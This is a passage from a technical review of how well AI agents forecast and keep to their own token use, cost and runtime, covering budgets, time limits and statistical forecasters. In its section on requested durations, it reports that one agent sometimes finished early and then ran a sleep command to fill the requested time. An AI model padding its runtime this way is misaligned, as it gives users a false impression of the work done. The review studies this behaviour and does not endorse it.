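Smékal found a different cost breakdown with Kimi K3. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, while new input made up 13% of the cost and cached input the remaining 36%. The two findings are compatible because the breakdown depends on prices, how often input is read from the cache, and the length of the run. A forecast of total tokens is therefore a poor basis for a cost estimate unless it separates output, new input and cached input.

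### Cheaper models that cost more

Because models differ so much in how many tokens they use, a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Chen and colleagues compared eight models on nine sets of tasks, such as mathematics, science questions and programming, most of which didn't involve the long sequence of calls an agent makes. They defined a model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices. In 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. When they extended the study to twelve sets, including agent tasks, this happened in 32% of comparisons. In the larger study, Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more over all tasks.

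Thinking tokens caused most of the reversals in the first study. On one probability problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the correct answer in a similar way, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much despite its lower prices. Leaving thinking tokens out of the calculation reduced the number of reversals by 70%. In the extended study, the number of calls was another major cause, because some models needed up to ten times as many as others for the same task.

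In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions. This result is less informative than it looks because Gemini reasoned at length while Haiku used almost no thinking tokens. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) also notes that Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting. Since reasoning effort alone changed Kimi K3's costs several-fold, the same pair of models might rank differently at other settings. To find the cheapest option, a user needs a token forecast for each model at the setting they plan to use.

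### Agents' forecasts of their own tokens

For the forecasts, Bai and colleagues gave the agent the same problem and tools, but told it to estimate how many tokens a repair would need instead of making the repair. It could search the code, read files and run existing tests, but not change the source code. It then had to report its expected input and output tokens, its confidence, and a breakdown by phase, from exploring the repository to final review. A worked example in the instructions showed an agent inspecting another repository and forecasting 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Each model made three forecasts for each of the 500 problems.

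The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input was harder to forecast than output for every model except Kimi K2, which had the highest correlation for input, 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the other models for both input and output. The researchers averaged their token figures over four runs of each problem, which removes some of the chance variation a user would face with a single run.

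All eight models usually underestimated how many tokens they would use. The error was largest for input tokens, where the forecasts stayed in a fairly narrow range while actual use rose into the millions. The researchers removed the worked example to check whether it had caused the low guesses. Most models then failed to follow the instructions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still produced forecasts, but these were even further below actual use, and the correlations between the two fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

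The models also varied widely in how many tokens they used to make a forecast. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% of the tokens that the task itself took, and Sonnet 4.5 used 32%. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens for the forecast as for the task.

### What a correlation of 0.39 is good for

A correlation of 0.39 means that, even after the best straight-line correction, the forecasts explain only 15% (0.39²) of the variance in token use between problems. The standard deviation of the remaining errors is 92% of what it would be if the forecast for every problem were simply the average token use. Using these forecasts to price a single task would be hardly better than quoting the average price for all tasks.

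The forecasts are more useful for picking out tasks likely to use many tokens. If forecasts and actual use follow bell curves, about 38% of the problems in the top fifth by forecast would also be in the top fifth by actual use, compared with 20% of problems picked at random. Bai and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to warn users or ask for approval before an expensive run. If users were warned about the top fifth by forecast, most warnings would be false alarms, which is acceptable if responding to one takes a few seconds.

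The forecast also has to use fewer tokens than it saves. Suppose the standard deviation of token use between tasks is as large as the mean, and a user cancels the 20% of tasks with the highest forecasts. With a correlation of 0.39, cancelling them saves about 31% of the tokens that all the tasks would have used. Sonnet 4.5's forecasts use 32%, so the user would be slightly worse off even if the cancelled tasks had no value. A forecast that uses 6%, like GPT-5.2's, could save tokens overall even with a weaker correlation.

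Ouyang and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts made before starting a task had a mean absolute error of 152,000 tokens, close to the 144,000 of a statistical model trained on past runs. But the agents were far too confident, and their 90% ranges contained the actual token count only 52.7% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ranges would have to be about 2.3 times as wide to reach 90%. A user who set a token budget at the top of such a range would exceed it much more often than the agent's stated confidence implies.

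In Smékal's experiment, running a task once at low effort made the forecast of its cost much more accurate. He used four of his five tasks to learn how cost changes with the task description and the reasoning effort, and forecast the cost of the fifth. Without any run of the fifth task, the forecasts had a median error of 161% and a correlation of 0.08 with the cost of individual runs. One trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36% and raised the correlation to 0.72. Nine more runs reduced the error only to 25%.

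The comparison with Bai and colleagues' correlations is rough, because Smékal had only five tasks and their median costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. One run is enough to place a task within such a wide range. The agent solved four of the five tasks in at least 98% of runs, so the trial run usually finished the job, which may make a forecast unnecessary for a one-off task. The method is most useful to someone who will run the same kind of task many times or at a higher effort.

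### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents tend to guess too many minutes and too few tokens. They can make both errors on the same task because runtime also depends on speed. Suppose an agent forecasts 15 minutes and 20,000 output tokens, which implies about 22 tokens per second. It then writes 40,000 tokens at 80 per second, roughly the speed that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable 5.1, and its tools take another two minutes. The run lasts a little over ten minutes, so the agent forecast about 45% more time than it needed and half the tokens it produced.

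Agents' overestimates of time, mainly on short tasks, probably come in part from falling back on how long the work would take a person. Agents have no such fallback for tokens, because people rarely write down how many tokens an agent needs to repair a program.

Agents may forecast too few tokens because they don't count re-reading. In the example from the first section, the context holds 88,000 tokens by the last of 40 calls, but the model has read 1.96 million in total. An agent that counted each piece of text once would underestimate the total by a factor of 22. An agent that accounted for re-reading but expected 20 calls instead of 40 would forecast 580,000 tokens, still too low by a factor of 3.4. If the calls were equally long, its forecasts of output and time would be too low by a factor of only about 2.

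Bai and colleagues' instructions don't rule out this mistake. They define input as all the tokens sent to the model, but don't mention that the harness sends the history again with each call. In the worked example, the files that the agent lists for its initial reading of the code total about 130,000 tokens, but its input forecast for that phase is 450,000, with no explanation of the difference. By contrast, *BAGEN* (2026), which asks agents during a run how many more tokens they need, states that the input of every later call counts.

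Re-reading would explain why input forecasts were further off than output forecasts, and why they got worse without an example with a figure above a million. It can't explain why agents also underestimated output tokens, because the model writes each of those only once. The agents must also have underestimated the number of calls or the amount of writing per call.

The studies also used different models and tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested models from 2026 on a mixture of tasks that doesn't include SWE-bench Verified, and their agents forecast from the task description alone. But differences between models can't fully explain why some guesses were too high and others too low, because GPT-5 guessed too many minutes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* and too few tokens in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Programming tasks don't seem to be the cause of low guesses either, since GPT-5.5 and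 Opus 4.8 overestimated their average runtimes on ProgramBench. It's also unclear whether inspecting the code first leads to low guesses, since it made GPT-5.6 Sol's time forecasts longer.

None of these studies asked agents to forecast both minutes and tokens for the same runs, and no other study seems to have done so. Such an experiment could ask an agent to forecast the number of calls, input tokens, output tokens and minutes before it starts a task. If the forecast of calls was about right but the forecast of input tokens was far too low, the agent probably left out re-reading. If both forecasts were too low, it would have underestimated the work. If the forecasts of calls and output tokens were about right but the forecast of minutes was too high, it would have misjudged the speed of the model or its tools. The harness can record all four quantities, so the main change would be asking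 the agent for more forecasts.

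## Experiments: giving agents a duration or a budget

A user who can set how long an agent works doesn't need to forecast the duration. The user can request a duration, such as two hours, and rely on the agent to keep to it, as a contract algorithm would. Alternatively, the harness can enforce a limit on time, tokens or tool calls.

### Requested durations

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for set durations on the 222 AgentTime tasks. Each task description ended with an instruction that began "Please work on this task for a full" and named a number of minutes or hours. Each agent did every task three times in fresh sessions, and each duration was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock, and the only enforced limit was a hidden cutoff that ended any run that reached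 twice the task's longest request. The experiment produced 1,991 runs, excluding seven that Fable refused.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Too short | Too long | Typical factor | Slope within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |

The slope measures how much an agent's runtime on the same task rose with the requested duration. When the request was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. An agent asked to work for 75 seconds counts as on time only if it finishes within 4 seconds of the request, and a single call can take longer than 4 seconds.

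Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest requests, typically taking 1.8 times the requested time, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after 30% of the requested time. An agent that ignored the requests and always took the middle duration could have done about as well. It would have missed the shortest and longest requests by a factor of 4 and matched the middle one, for a typical error of a factor of 2.5.

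Fable responded much more to the requested duration on open-ended tasks. On five benchmarks with such tasks, including optimization contests and replicating research papers, its slope was 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the other 13. Because these tasks have no endpoint, the requested duration influences more when Fable stops. But Fable still didn't keep to the requested time. On one contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its runtime rose roughly in proportion to the request, but it never used more than 41% of the time.

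Fable ran in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, so the harness might have caused the difference. The researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks with requests of up to 80 minutes. Fable's slope was 0.07 in Claude Code and 0.23 in Codex, while Astra's was 0.78 in Claude Code and 0.92 in Codex. Changing the harness moved the slope by about 0.15, compared with about 0.7 for changing the model. The harness still matters to a user who needs precision, since Astra ended 61% of these runs on time in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of that drop.

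Fable had trouble with short time limits partly because, on the hardest questions, it thought before checking the clock and counted time only from that first check. In Codex, it had 75 seconds for a chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and it answered after 15 minutes.

### Ending on time without working

An agent can also fill the requested time by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used timestamped transcripts to classify 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it re-checked earlier work. Some of that checking may have been useful, but it didn't change the result.

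Astra made 49 on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions, and in 11 of them it changed the result or ran a necessary job in the last fifth of the run. Fable had only four on-time runs on such tasks and was working near the end of all four. On one exam question, though, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds, had its answer after about 20, and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

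Extra time usually didn't improve the score. Between the shortest request and the longest, which was typically 16 times as long, the score rose on only 23% to 25% of tasks and stayed the same on nearly two thirds. For Astra it fell on about 13% of tasks, which suggests that some of the increases were also due to chance. A short request can lower the score on a task that needs more time. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when the request was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour.

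### Controlling time without forecasting it

Astra kept to requested durations far more closely than it forecast its own runtimes, which it typically misjudged by a factor of 2.9. An agent has to forecast its natural runtime before it has seen any of the difficulties, but when given a duration it can check the clock, continue if time remains and adjust its pace as it works. It may therefore finish exactly on time without knowing how long the task needed.

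For Fable, the two errors were about the same size, typically a factor of 2.86 for requests and 2.6 for forecasts. If a task has a clear end, asking Fable 5.1 for a forecast tells the user at least as much about when it will finish as setting a duration does. With Astra, the user can set the duration but then has to ask what the agent will have achieved by then.

### Limits of several hours

More time helps much more when a task is open-ended and hard. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up database software and designing an electric aircraft, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. It also tested six models with shorter limits, starting at 1/128 of the full time and doubling at each step, and every model scored higher with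 more time.

The GPT models scored highest under short time limits, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at the full limit, with 54.6% to GPT-6 Astra's 44.2%. These results don't contradict the small gains in AgentTime. Most AgentTime tasks have a point of completion, whereas Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a strong agent already came close to the best attainable result.

Across 14 models, 91% of these runs ended when the agent submitted its final work rather than when it reached the limit. On average, Astra used 95% of the available time, Fable 5.2 used 86% and Fable 5.1 used 65%. The Claude models stopped after about the same share of the limit whether it was short or long. On open-ended work, a limit can therefore act much like a requested duration, and a rough runtime forecast for Fable 5.2 is 86% of the limit the user sets.

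Time limits don't work for every agent. In the AutoLab runs that Zheng and colleagues analysed, agents often quit long before the limit, and they checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs. Among the final messages of agents that stopped by themselves, 86.7% included a claim that the work was complete and 3.4% included a mention of the time.

### Limits on tool calls

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) limited the number of tool calls instead of the time. Its main experiments used web-search agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, raising the limit from 50 searches to 100 increased accuracy only from 12.4% to 12.6%. The agent made about 14 searches on average, and fewer than 1% of runs reached 50. It usually stopped because it judged that it had the answer or was stuck.

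The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which after every tool result shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many remain. It also includes advice to explore widely at first and narrow the search as the budget shrinks. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker reached 12.8% accuracy at 6.8 cents per question, compared with 9.9 cents for the agent without it at the limit of 100.

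A larger system, BATS, also makes a plan, checks each proposed answer and starts new attempts until the budget runs out. It reached 24.6%, but at about $1.10 per question, 11 times the cost of the ordinary agent. Much of the gain therefore came from doing more work, but on a sample of 200 questions, BATS also beat a majority vote among repeated attempts by the ordinary agent at comparable cost.

On programming tasks, the limit itself mattered far more. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with these results (the last column divides the cost per task by the share solved):

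| Limit on tool calls | Tracker | Solved | Average calls | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5¢ | 50¢ |
| 60 | No | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4¢ | 38¢ |
| 70 | No | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6¢ | 34¢ |
| 50 | Yes | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9¢ | 34¢ |
| 70 | Yes | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3¢ | 33¢ |

Without the tracker, the limit of 50 calls cut off many runs that were close to success. Allowing 20 more calls added 3.1 cents to the average cost and led to 131 more solved problems, at about 12 cents per additional solution. The lower limit reduced the cost per run but raised the cost per solved problem, because the harness stopped runs after most of the work had been paid for.

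### Limits on tokens

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that a limit had the opposite effect. In the main experiment, a small open model repaired short Python programs and learned after each attempt how many tests had passed. Some runs had only a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, while others had an enforced limit of 1,532, enough for about two attempts. The limit reduced the share of successful runs from 73.5% to 53.5%, but it also cut the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179.

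The saving was so large because a quarter of the runs without the limit continued to the safety ceiling and used most of the tokens. Removing the limit solved more tasks, but each additional solution took about 47,000 tokens, 40 times the average under the limit. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the additional solutions took fewer tokens than the average one.

The two experiments differ in how likely an unsolved run was to succeed soon after the limit. In the SWE-bench runs, many solutions came between the 50th and 70th calls, so stopping at 50 was a mistake for almost any user. In the Python repairs, most successes came in the early attempts, and a run that had failed twice would probably keep failing and use many more tokens. Whether the extra solutions justify 47,000 tokens each depends on the value of a repair.

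In an experiment by Nabi and colleagues, telling agents their budget didn't help. The experiment compared a sentence stating the budget with a placebo, an unrelated sentence of the same length. Agents told their budget solved 57.9% of tasks, and agents given the placebo solved 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing agents their remaining tokens at each turn didn't produce a substantial gain either. Adding the placebo raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points compared with adding no sentence.

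Liu and colleagues tested the Budget Tracker without a placebo, so that placebo effect is a reason for caution about their result. But the tracker's gain of 18.6 points at 50 calls is much larger than 7.2. The tracker also comes with advice on how to use the budget, and an agent with 50 calls has more room to change its plan than one with two attempts. The two results are compatible if knowing a budget helps only capable agents with enough steps to plan.

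### Deadlines of seconds

*Timely Machine* gave models seconds or minutes to answer exam questions. The researchers timed each model on each question with no limit, then set limits of 0.75, 1, 2 and 3 times that duration. At 0.75 times, Qwen3-8B finished 30% to 48% of its answers on time, depending on the set of questions, and GPT-5.1 finished 33% to 48%. These rates show little control over timing, because some answers would have met the limit by chance.

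The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of answers that kept to a time limit. They then trained it further by trial and error, either with a reward for correct answers alone or with one that also depended on the time. Answers that came too late earned nothing. These are the shares finished on time at 0.75 times the normal duration:

| Training | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH (mathematics) |
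|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Examples, then reward for correctness | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples, then reward with time | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The reward that included time added 4 to 7 points on two sets and nothing on the third. Ordinary training largely undid what the model had learned. Even the best version missed nearly half of its deadlines.

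The same project showed how tool speed affects which model does best. The researchers used text adventure games, where the agent types an action and reads the result, because they could set any delay. In one game without delays, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 32 billion over 50 to 120 seconds, because it could take more actions. When every action took about 50 seconds, all the models had roughly the same number of turns, and the largest did best in all four games. Slow tools are common in practice. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took 54% to 73% of the time under wall-clock budgets, so the budget mainly restricted how much code an agent could run.

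### Deciding whether another step is worth it

A fixed limit is the same for every task. An agent could instead weigh the resources each step uses against the step's expected benefit, as in the theory of when to give up. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts by testing this idea with a simple game. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can choose a box immediately or check one first, which multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor γ. The paper's rule is to choose the most likely box if its probability of containing the prize is above γ, and otherwise to check it.

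Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, choosing at once is worth 0.6, while even certain success after one check is worth 0.5. If γ is 0.9, checking first is worth 0.864. The rule isn't quite optimal, since following it at γ = 0.65 means making a check worth 0.585 when choosing at once is worth 0.6. But it is close enough to test whether a model takes into account how much each check reduces the reward.

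Qwen3-8B followed the rule in 23% of 100 games when given γ but not the probabilities, and in 94% when given both. Applying the rule reliably requires the probabilities, so the 23% result is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. The 94% result shows that a small model can weigh cost against uncertainty once it has the numbers.

In more realistic tasks, those numbers have to be estimated. Ding and colleagues had a model answer trivia questions either from memory or after a search that carried a penalty. Giving it a corrected estimate of how likely its own answer was to be right raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In another task, the agent had to load a data file of unknown format, and could either test the format first or run its code immediately. After training with a reward that included the penalties for each action, the agent always tested first, even when the penalty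 for running code was small. When it also received a prediction of the format based on the file's name, it adapted to the penalties, and the reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. Both gains from adding a forecast were small, but in the second task training alone had not made the forecast unnecessary.

### What a user still has to forecast

A time limit doesn't determine how much a run costs. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both used 95% of the time limit on average, but an attempt cost $52 with Sol and $235 with Astra. A limit on tokens or dollars controls the cost directly, but the user then has to forecast whether the agent will succeed within that limit. *BAGEN* lets the agent revise that forecast during the run or answer that the task is impossible.

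To choose a limit, a user needs to know when runs succeed, which the average runtime doesn't show. With a 50-call limit on SWE-bench Verified, the agent averaged 46 calls, but the average was that low only because the limit cut off longer runs. A better method is to run a sample of similar tasks with a generous limit and record the call at which each one succeeds. The user can then calculate how many successes any lower limit would have prevented and how much it would have saved.

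This calculation assumes that the agent works the same way under the lower limit, which is reasonable if the harness enforces the limit without telling the agent. If the agent knows the limit, its behavior may change, so the user has to repeat the sample with the limit in place. Cole and colleagues found such changes even in runs that never reached the limit.

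## Statistical models trained on past runs

A harness can record the length of every run, and a forecaster can use those records instead of asking the agent for an estimate. The usual approach is to fit a statistical model that relates a task's measurable features to the time or tokens it took, then apply the model to new tasks. Computer scientists have forecast the running times of other programs this way since at least the mid-1990s.

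### Predicting how long a solver will run

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) compared the main methods on 11 solvers and 35 sets of problems, including logic formulas, scheduling-type optimization and shortest tours. It described each problem with 64 to 138 numbers, which included simple ones such as the problem's size and measurements of a solver's progress during a few seconds of work on it. The best method overall was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown with some randomness.

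On a mixture of logic problems from solver competitions, running times spanned almost six orders of magnitude. The forest's root-mean-square error was 0.47 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of just under 3. That measure gives extra weight to large misses, so the typical factor would be about 2.4 if the errors follow a bell curve. Errors were much larger for the hardest combinations, and forecasts for one commercial optimizer were off by a factor of about 15. Imprecise forecasts can still be useful. SATzilla, which predicts how long several solvers would take and picks the fastest, won five medals at each of two competitions with forecasts that were right only to within about a factor of ten.

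Hutter and colleagues stopped any run that reached an hour, and in their main experiments they counted those runs as having taken an hour. This makes the hardest problems look easier than they are. The random forests' predictions improved when they used methods from survival analysis, which treat the hour as a lower bound.

Regression also works well for the jobs that train and run language models. Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, timed small models generating text with different settings. Claude Opus 5.5, which forecast each time from a description of the job, had 4.5 times the error of a random forest fitted to just 32 measured configurations. When Claude was given five examples with their times, its error fell so much that the comparison with the forest became inconclusive. For one type of training job, Claude had the lowest percentage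 error of any method, even without examples.

Agent runs are harder to forecast than either kind of program. A solver's input file contains the whole problem, but a bug report doesn't contain the code, test results or error messages that will determine what the agent does. Agent runs also vary more by chance. When Molakalapalli and colleagues ran the same text-generation job three times, its running time typically varied by about 3%, while token use often varies by a third or more between runs of the same agent task. Users also replace the model behind an agent every few months, whereas a solver stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

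### Describing a run in segments

TokenCast, the forecasting system that Ouyang and colleagues built, deals with the missing information by revising its forecast after every call. It divides a run into segments of one or more consecutive calls, and describes each segment by three numbers:

- *n*, the number of calls
- *g*, the growth of the context from the start of the segment to its end
- *b*, the residual, which is everything the segment consumes beyond re-reading its starting context in each call

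If the context has *L* tokens when the segment starts, the segment uses a total of *nL* + *b* tokens. The residual *b* therefore includes the model's output and the tokens used to re-read text added during the segment.

Suppose segment A has 5 calls, starts with a context of 10,000 tokens, adds 8,000 to it and has a residual of 20,000. It uses

5 × 10,000 + 20,000 = 70,000 tokens.

Segment B follows with 4 calls and a residual of 15,000. Its context starts at 18,000 tokens, so it uses

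4 × 18,000 + 15,000 = 87,000 tokens.

The total is 157,000, of which 4 × 8,000 = 32,000 come from B re-reading what A added. To get this total from a single description of the combined segment, one adds the calls, the growth and the residuals, and then adds the re-reading:

*n* = *n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>

*g* = *g*<sub>A</sub> + *g*<sub>B</sub>

*b* = *b*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>B</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub> × *g*<sub>A</sub>

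Here the combined residual is 20,000 + 15,000 + 32,000 = 67,000, and 9 × 10,000 + 67,000 is again 157,000. The rule is exact no matter how the run is divided.

The forecaster has to predict these numbers, so its total can be wrong. If it expects A to add 10,000 tokens instead of 8,000, its total will be 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 tokens too high. If it expects B to take 6 calls instead of 4, with the same residual, its total will be 2 × 18,000 = 36,000 tokens too high. TokenCast therefore weights an error in context growth during training by the number of calls that follow, and an error in the number of calls by the length of the context.

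### Two forecasts and a range

TokenCast makes its predictions with LightGBM, software that fits a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It forecasts the remaining tokens in two ways. The direct forecast predicts the remainder as a single number. The composed forecast predicts the current or next segment, then the rest of the run given the context that segment should leave behind, and combines these two predictions with the rule above. Another model uses both forecasts and the difference between them to apply a correction.

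Before a run starts, the system has little information except the task description and sometimes a difficulty label. Once some calls have finished, it also has the tokens used so far, the latest tool results, recent errors and the agent's to-do list. The most informative features at that stage were the input length of the last call, the number of items left on the to-do list, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress, such as by editing a file or running a test.

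Two more models predict the lower and upper ends of a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time. Such ranges are often too narrow on new tasks, so the researchers used tasks they had set aside to measure how far the true totals fell outside the ranges, and widened all ranges accordingly. The lower end is never below what the run has already used.

### Accuracy before the start and during the run

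Ouyang and colleagues recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models in two harnesses. The tasks were 144 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and 96 questions that required searching, general knowledge or reading long documents. They kept all runs of a task together when splitting the data, so the system was never tested on a task it had trained on.

They compared TokenCast with forecasts by the agents themselves and with three methods that other researchers had designed to predict the length of a single answer. These are the mean absolute errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, in tokens. The last column averages over forecasts made after each completed call:

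| Forecast | Before the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs, the same for every task | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| The agent's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| Best of the three other methods | 157,000 | 115,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before a run started, the best forecast was only 20% better than predicting the same number for every task. An error of 144,000 tokens is also large when the median run used 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other.

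The constant guess's error also fell during the run, from 179,000 to 130,000, because there was less left to forecast. But TokenCast's advantage over that guess grew from 20% to 38%, so the completed calls helped it predict the rest of the run.

The other models and tasks show the same pattern. Before the start, TokenCast's error was on average 2.2% larger than that of the best rival for each combination of model and task set, and it was larger in 15 of the 24 combinations. During the run, once calls had finished, its error was 27.8% smaller on average and never larger than the best rival's. The comparison is slightly unfair to TokenCast, because a user would have to choose one rival in advance for all cases. The best rival before the start was often the agent's own forecast, which uses many tokens, while TokenCast's forecast takes about two milliseconds and requires no model calls.

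The segment description also improved the forecast only after the run had started. On the same software problems, the composed forecast's error before the run was 87% of the constant guess's error, compared with 82% for the direct forecast. During the run, the figures were 66% and 72%. Before the first call, the composed forecast has to predict every segment, and an error in an early segment carries over into the rest. Later in the run, it can continue from a known context length.

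The paper's figures for the long-document questions may be unreliable. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median run on these questions used 524,000 tokens in one harness and 1.03 million in the other, so a single guess for both harnesses should miss by at least 90,000 tokens on average, but the paper reports an average miss of 61,500.

TokenCast updates its forecast during a run. In one recorded example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a data-analysis library in 21 calls and 130 seconds, using 243,000 tokens. Before the run, TokenCast had forecast 195,000. At call 14, the agent failed to reproduce the bug because the installed version of another library lacked a feature, and the forecast rose to 282,000. One call later a workaround succeeded, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The agent's checks had now passed, but it used another 92,000 tokens, 38% of the total, to review its changes and submit them.

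A few extra calls can add many tokens to a run when the model is working with a long document. In one run, Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about such a document in its first call, but couldn't save the answer because the answer file already existed. It needed five more calls to replace the file and check the result, and each of them re-read about 130,000 tokens. The run used 787,000 tokens, compared with a forecast of 526,000 at the start.

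### How wide the ranges are

The ranges TokenCast predicted before a run started contained the true token total in 82.0% of repeated runs, below the 90% target but far above the 52.7% for the agents' own ranges. TokenCast's coverage was higher mainly because its ranges were wider, averaging 753,000 tokens compared with 354,000 for the agents'. A range that wide can help a provider set aside capacity, but a user can learn little from it about what one repair will cost. During the run, the coverage of TokenCast's updated ranges rose to 91.2%, and their average width fell to 379,000 tokens.

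### Stopping runs that will exceed their budget

A harness can use a forecast to stop a run early, as soon as the tokens already used plus the predicted remainder exceed the run's token limit. If the forecast is right, the run would have hit the limit anyway, and stopping early saves the tokens it would have used before then.

Ouyang and colleagues used 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench Verified to calculate how many tokens the forecasts would save. Averaged over seven budgets, the saving was 21.3%, and as many runs reached their recorded end as with fixed limits. The saving was 34.6% with a budget of 174,000 tokens, which was enough for only 30% of runs. It fell to 7.8% with a budget of 604,000, which was enough for 90% of runs and so left few to stop.

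However, the calculation counts a run as complete whether or not the repair worked. GPT-5.4 solved only 36% to 41% of these problems, so many of the runs that the controller let finish ended with a wrong answer. To save the tokens spent on those runs too, the harness would need to predict whether a run will succeed.

### Putting short jobs first

Forecasts too rough to plan a single run can still help a server schedule many. When more agents are waiting than the server can process at once, serving them in order of arrival can make many short jobs wait for one long one. Serving the shortest job first minimizes the average completion time when all jobs are already waiting and their lengths are known.

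For agents, the relevant length is that of the whole job. *Astraea* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two jobs on one server. Job A has three calls of 3 time units each, and job B has calls of 4, 1 and 2 units. If the server always runs the shorter next call, A finishes at time 9 and B at time 16, an average of 12.5. If it runs the job with less total work first, B finishes at 7 and A at 16, an average of 11.5. The paper also proves that finding the best order for such jobs is NP-hard, so practical systems rely on approximate rules. Astraea reduced average completion time by up to 25.5%, but it used the true output length of each next call, so this result doesn't show how well forecasts work.

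*Chimera* (Ni, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a random forest to predict the median number of output tokens a job still needs, based on the prompt's length and words, the model, and the current stage of the work. The server then handles the jobs with the smallest forecasts first. In a test with single models, ordering jobs by the length of the next call reduced time in the queue by 26% to 48% compared with order of arrival, and ordering them by the remaining length of the whole job reduced it by another 15% to 34%. To keep long jobs from waiting forever, the server temporarily moves a job to the front after passing over it too many times.

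The complete system was 1.2 to 2.4 times faster than its competitors on average, but some of the speedup came from sending easy requests to smaller models. Replacing the forecasts with the true lengths made almost no difference for one pair of models but a visible difference for another.

*JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler forecast, the number of steps a job has left. If the agent has written a plan, the forecast is the number of planned steps minus those already taken. Otherwise, the system finds past jobs of the same kind that had reached the same step in a similar state, such as just after an error, and averages how many more steps they took. If no past job matches closely, it ignores the state and uses all jobs of that kind that reached the step.

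Given two jobs, this method correctly identified the shorter one 84.1% of the time overall. It was always right for jobs with explicit plans and right in about 75% of pairs for the two kinds of agent without them, where guessing would be right in 50%. Yet the average job took 44.5 seconds with these forecasts, compared with 43.0 with perfect knowledge of the remaining steps. When the only change was to order jobs by remaining steps, the average fell from 82.5 seconds to 55.1. The full system, which also switches a technique for faster text generation on and off, was 1.18 to 2.10 times as fast as the best alternative.

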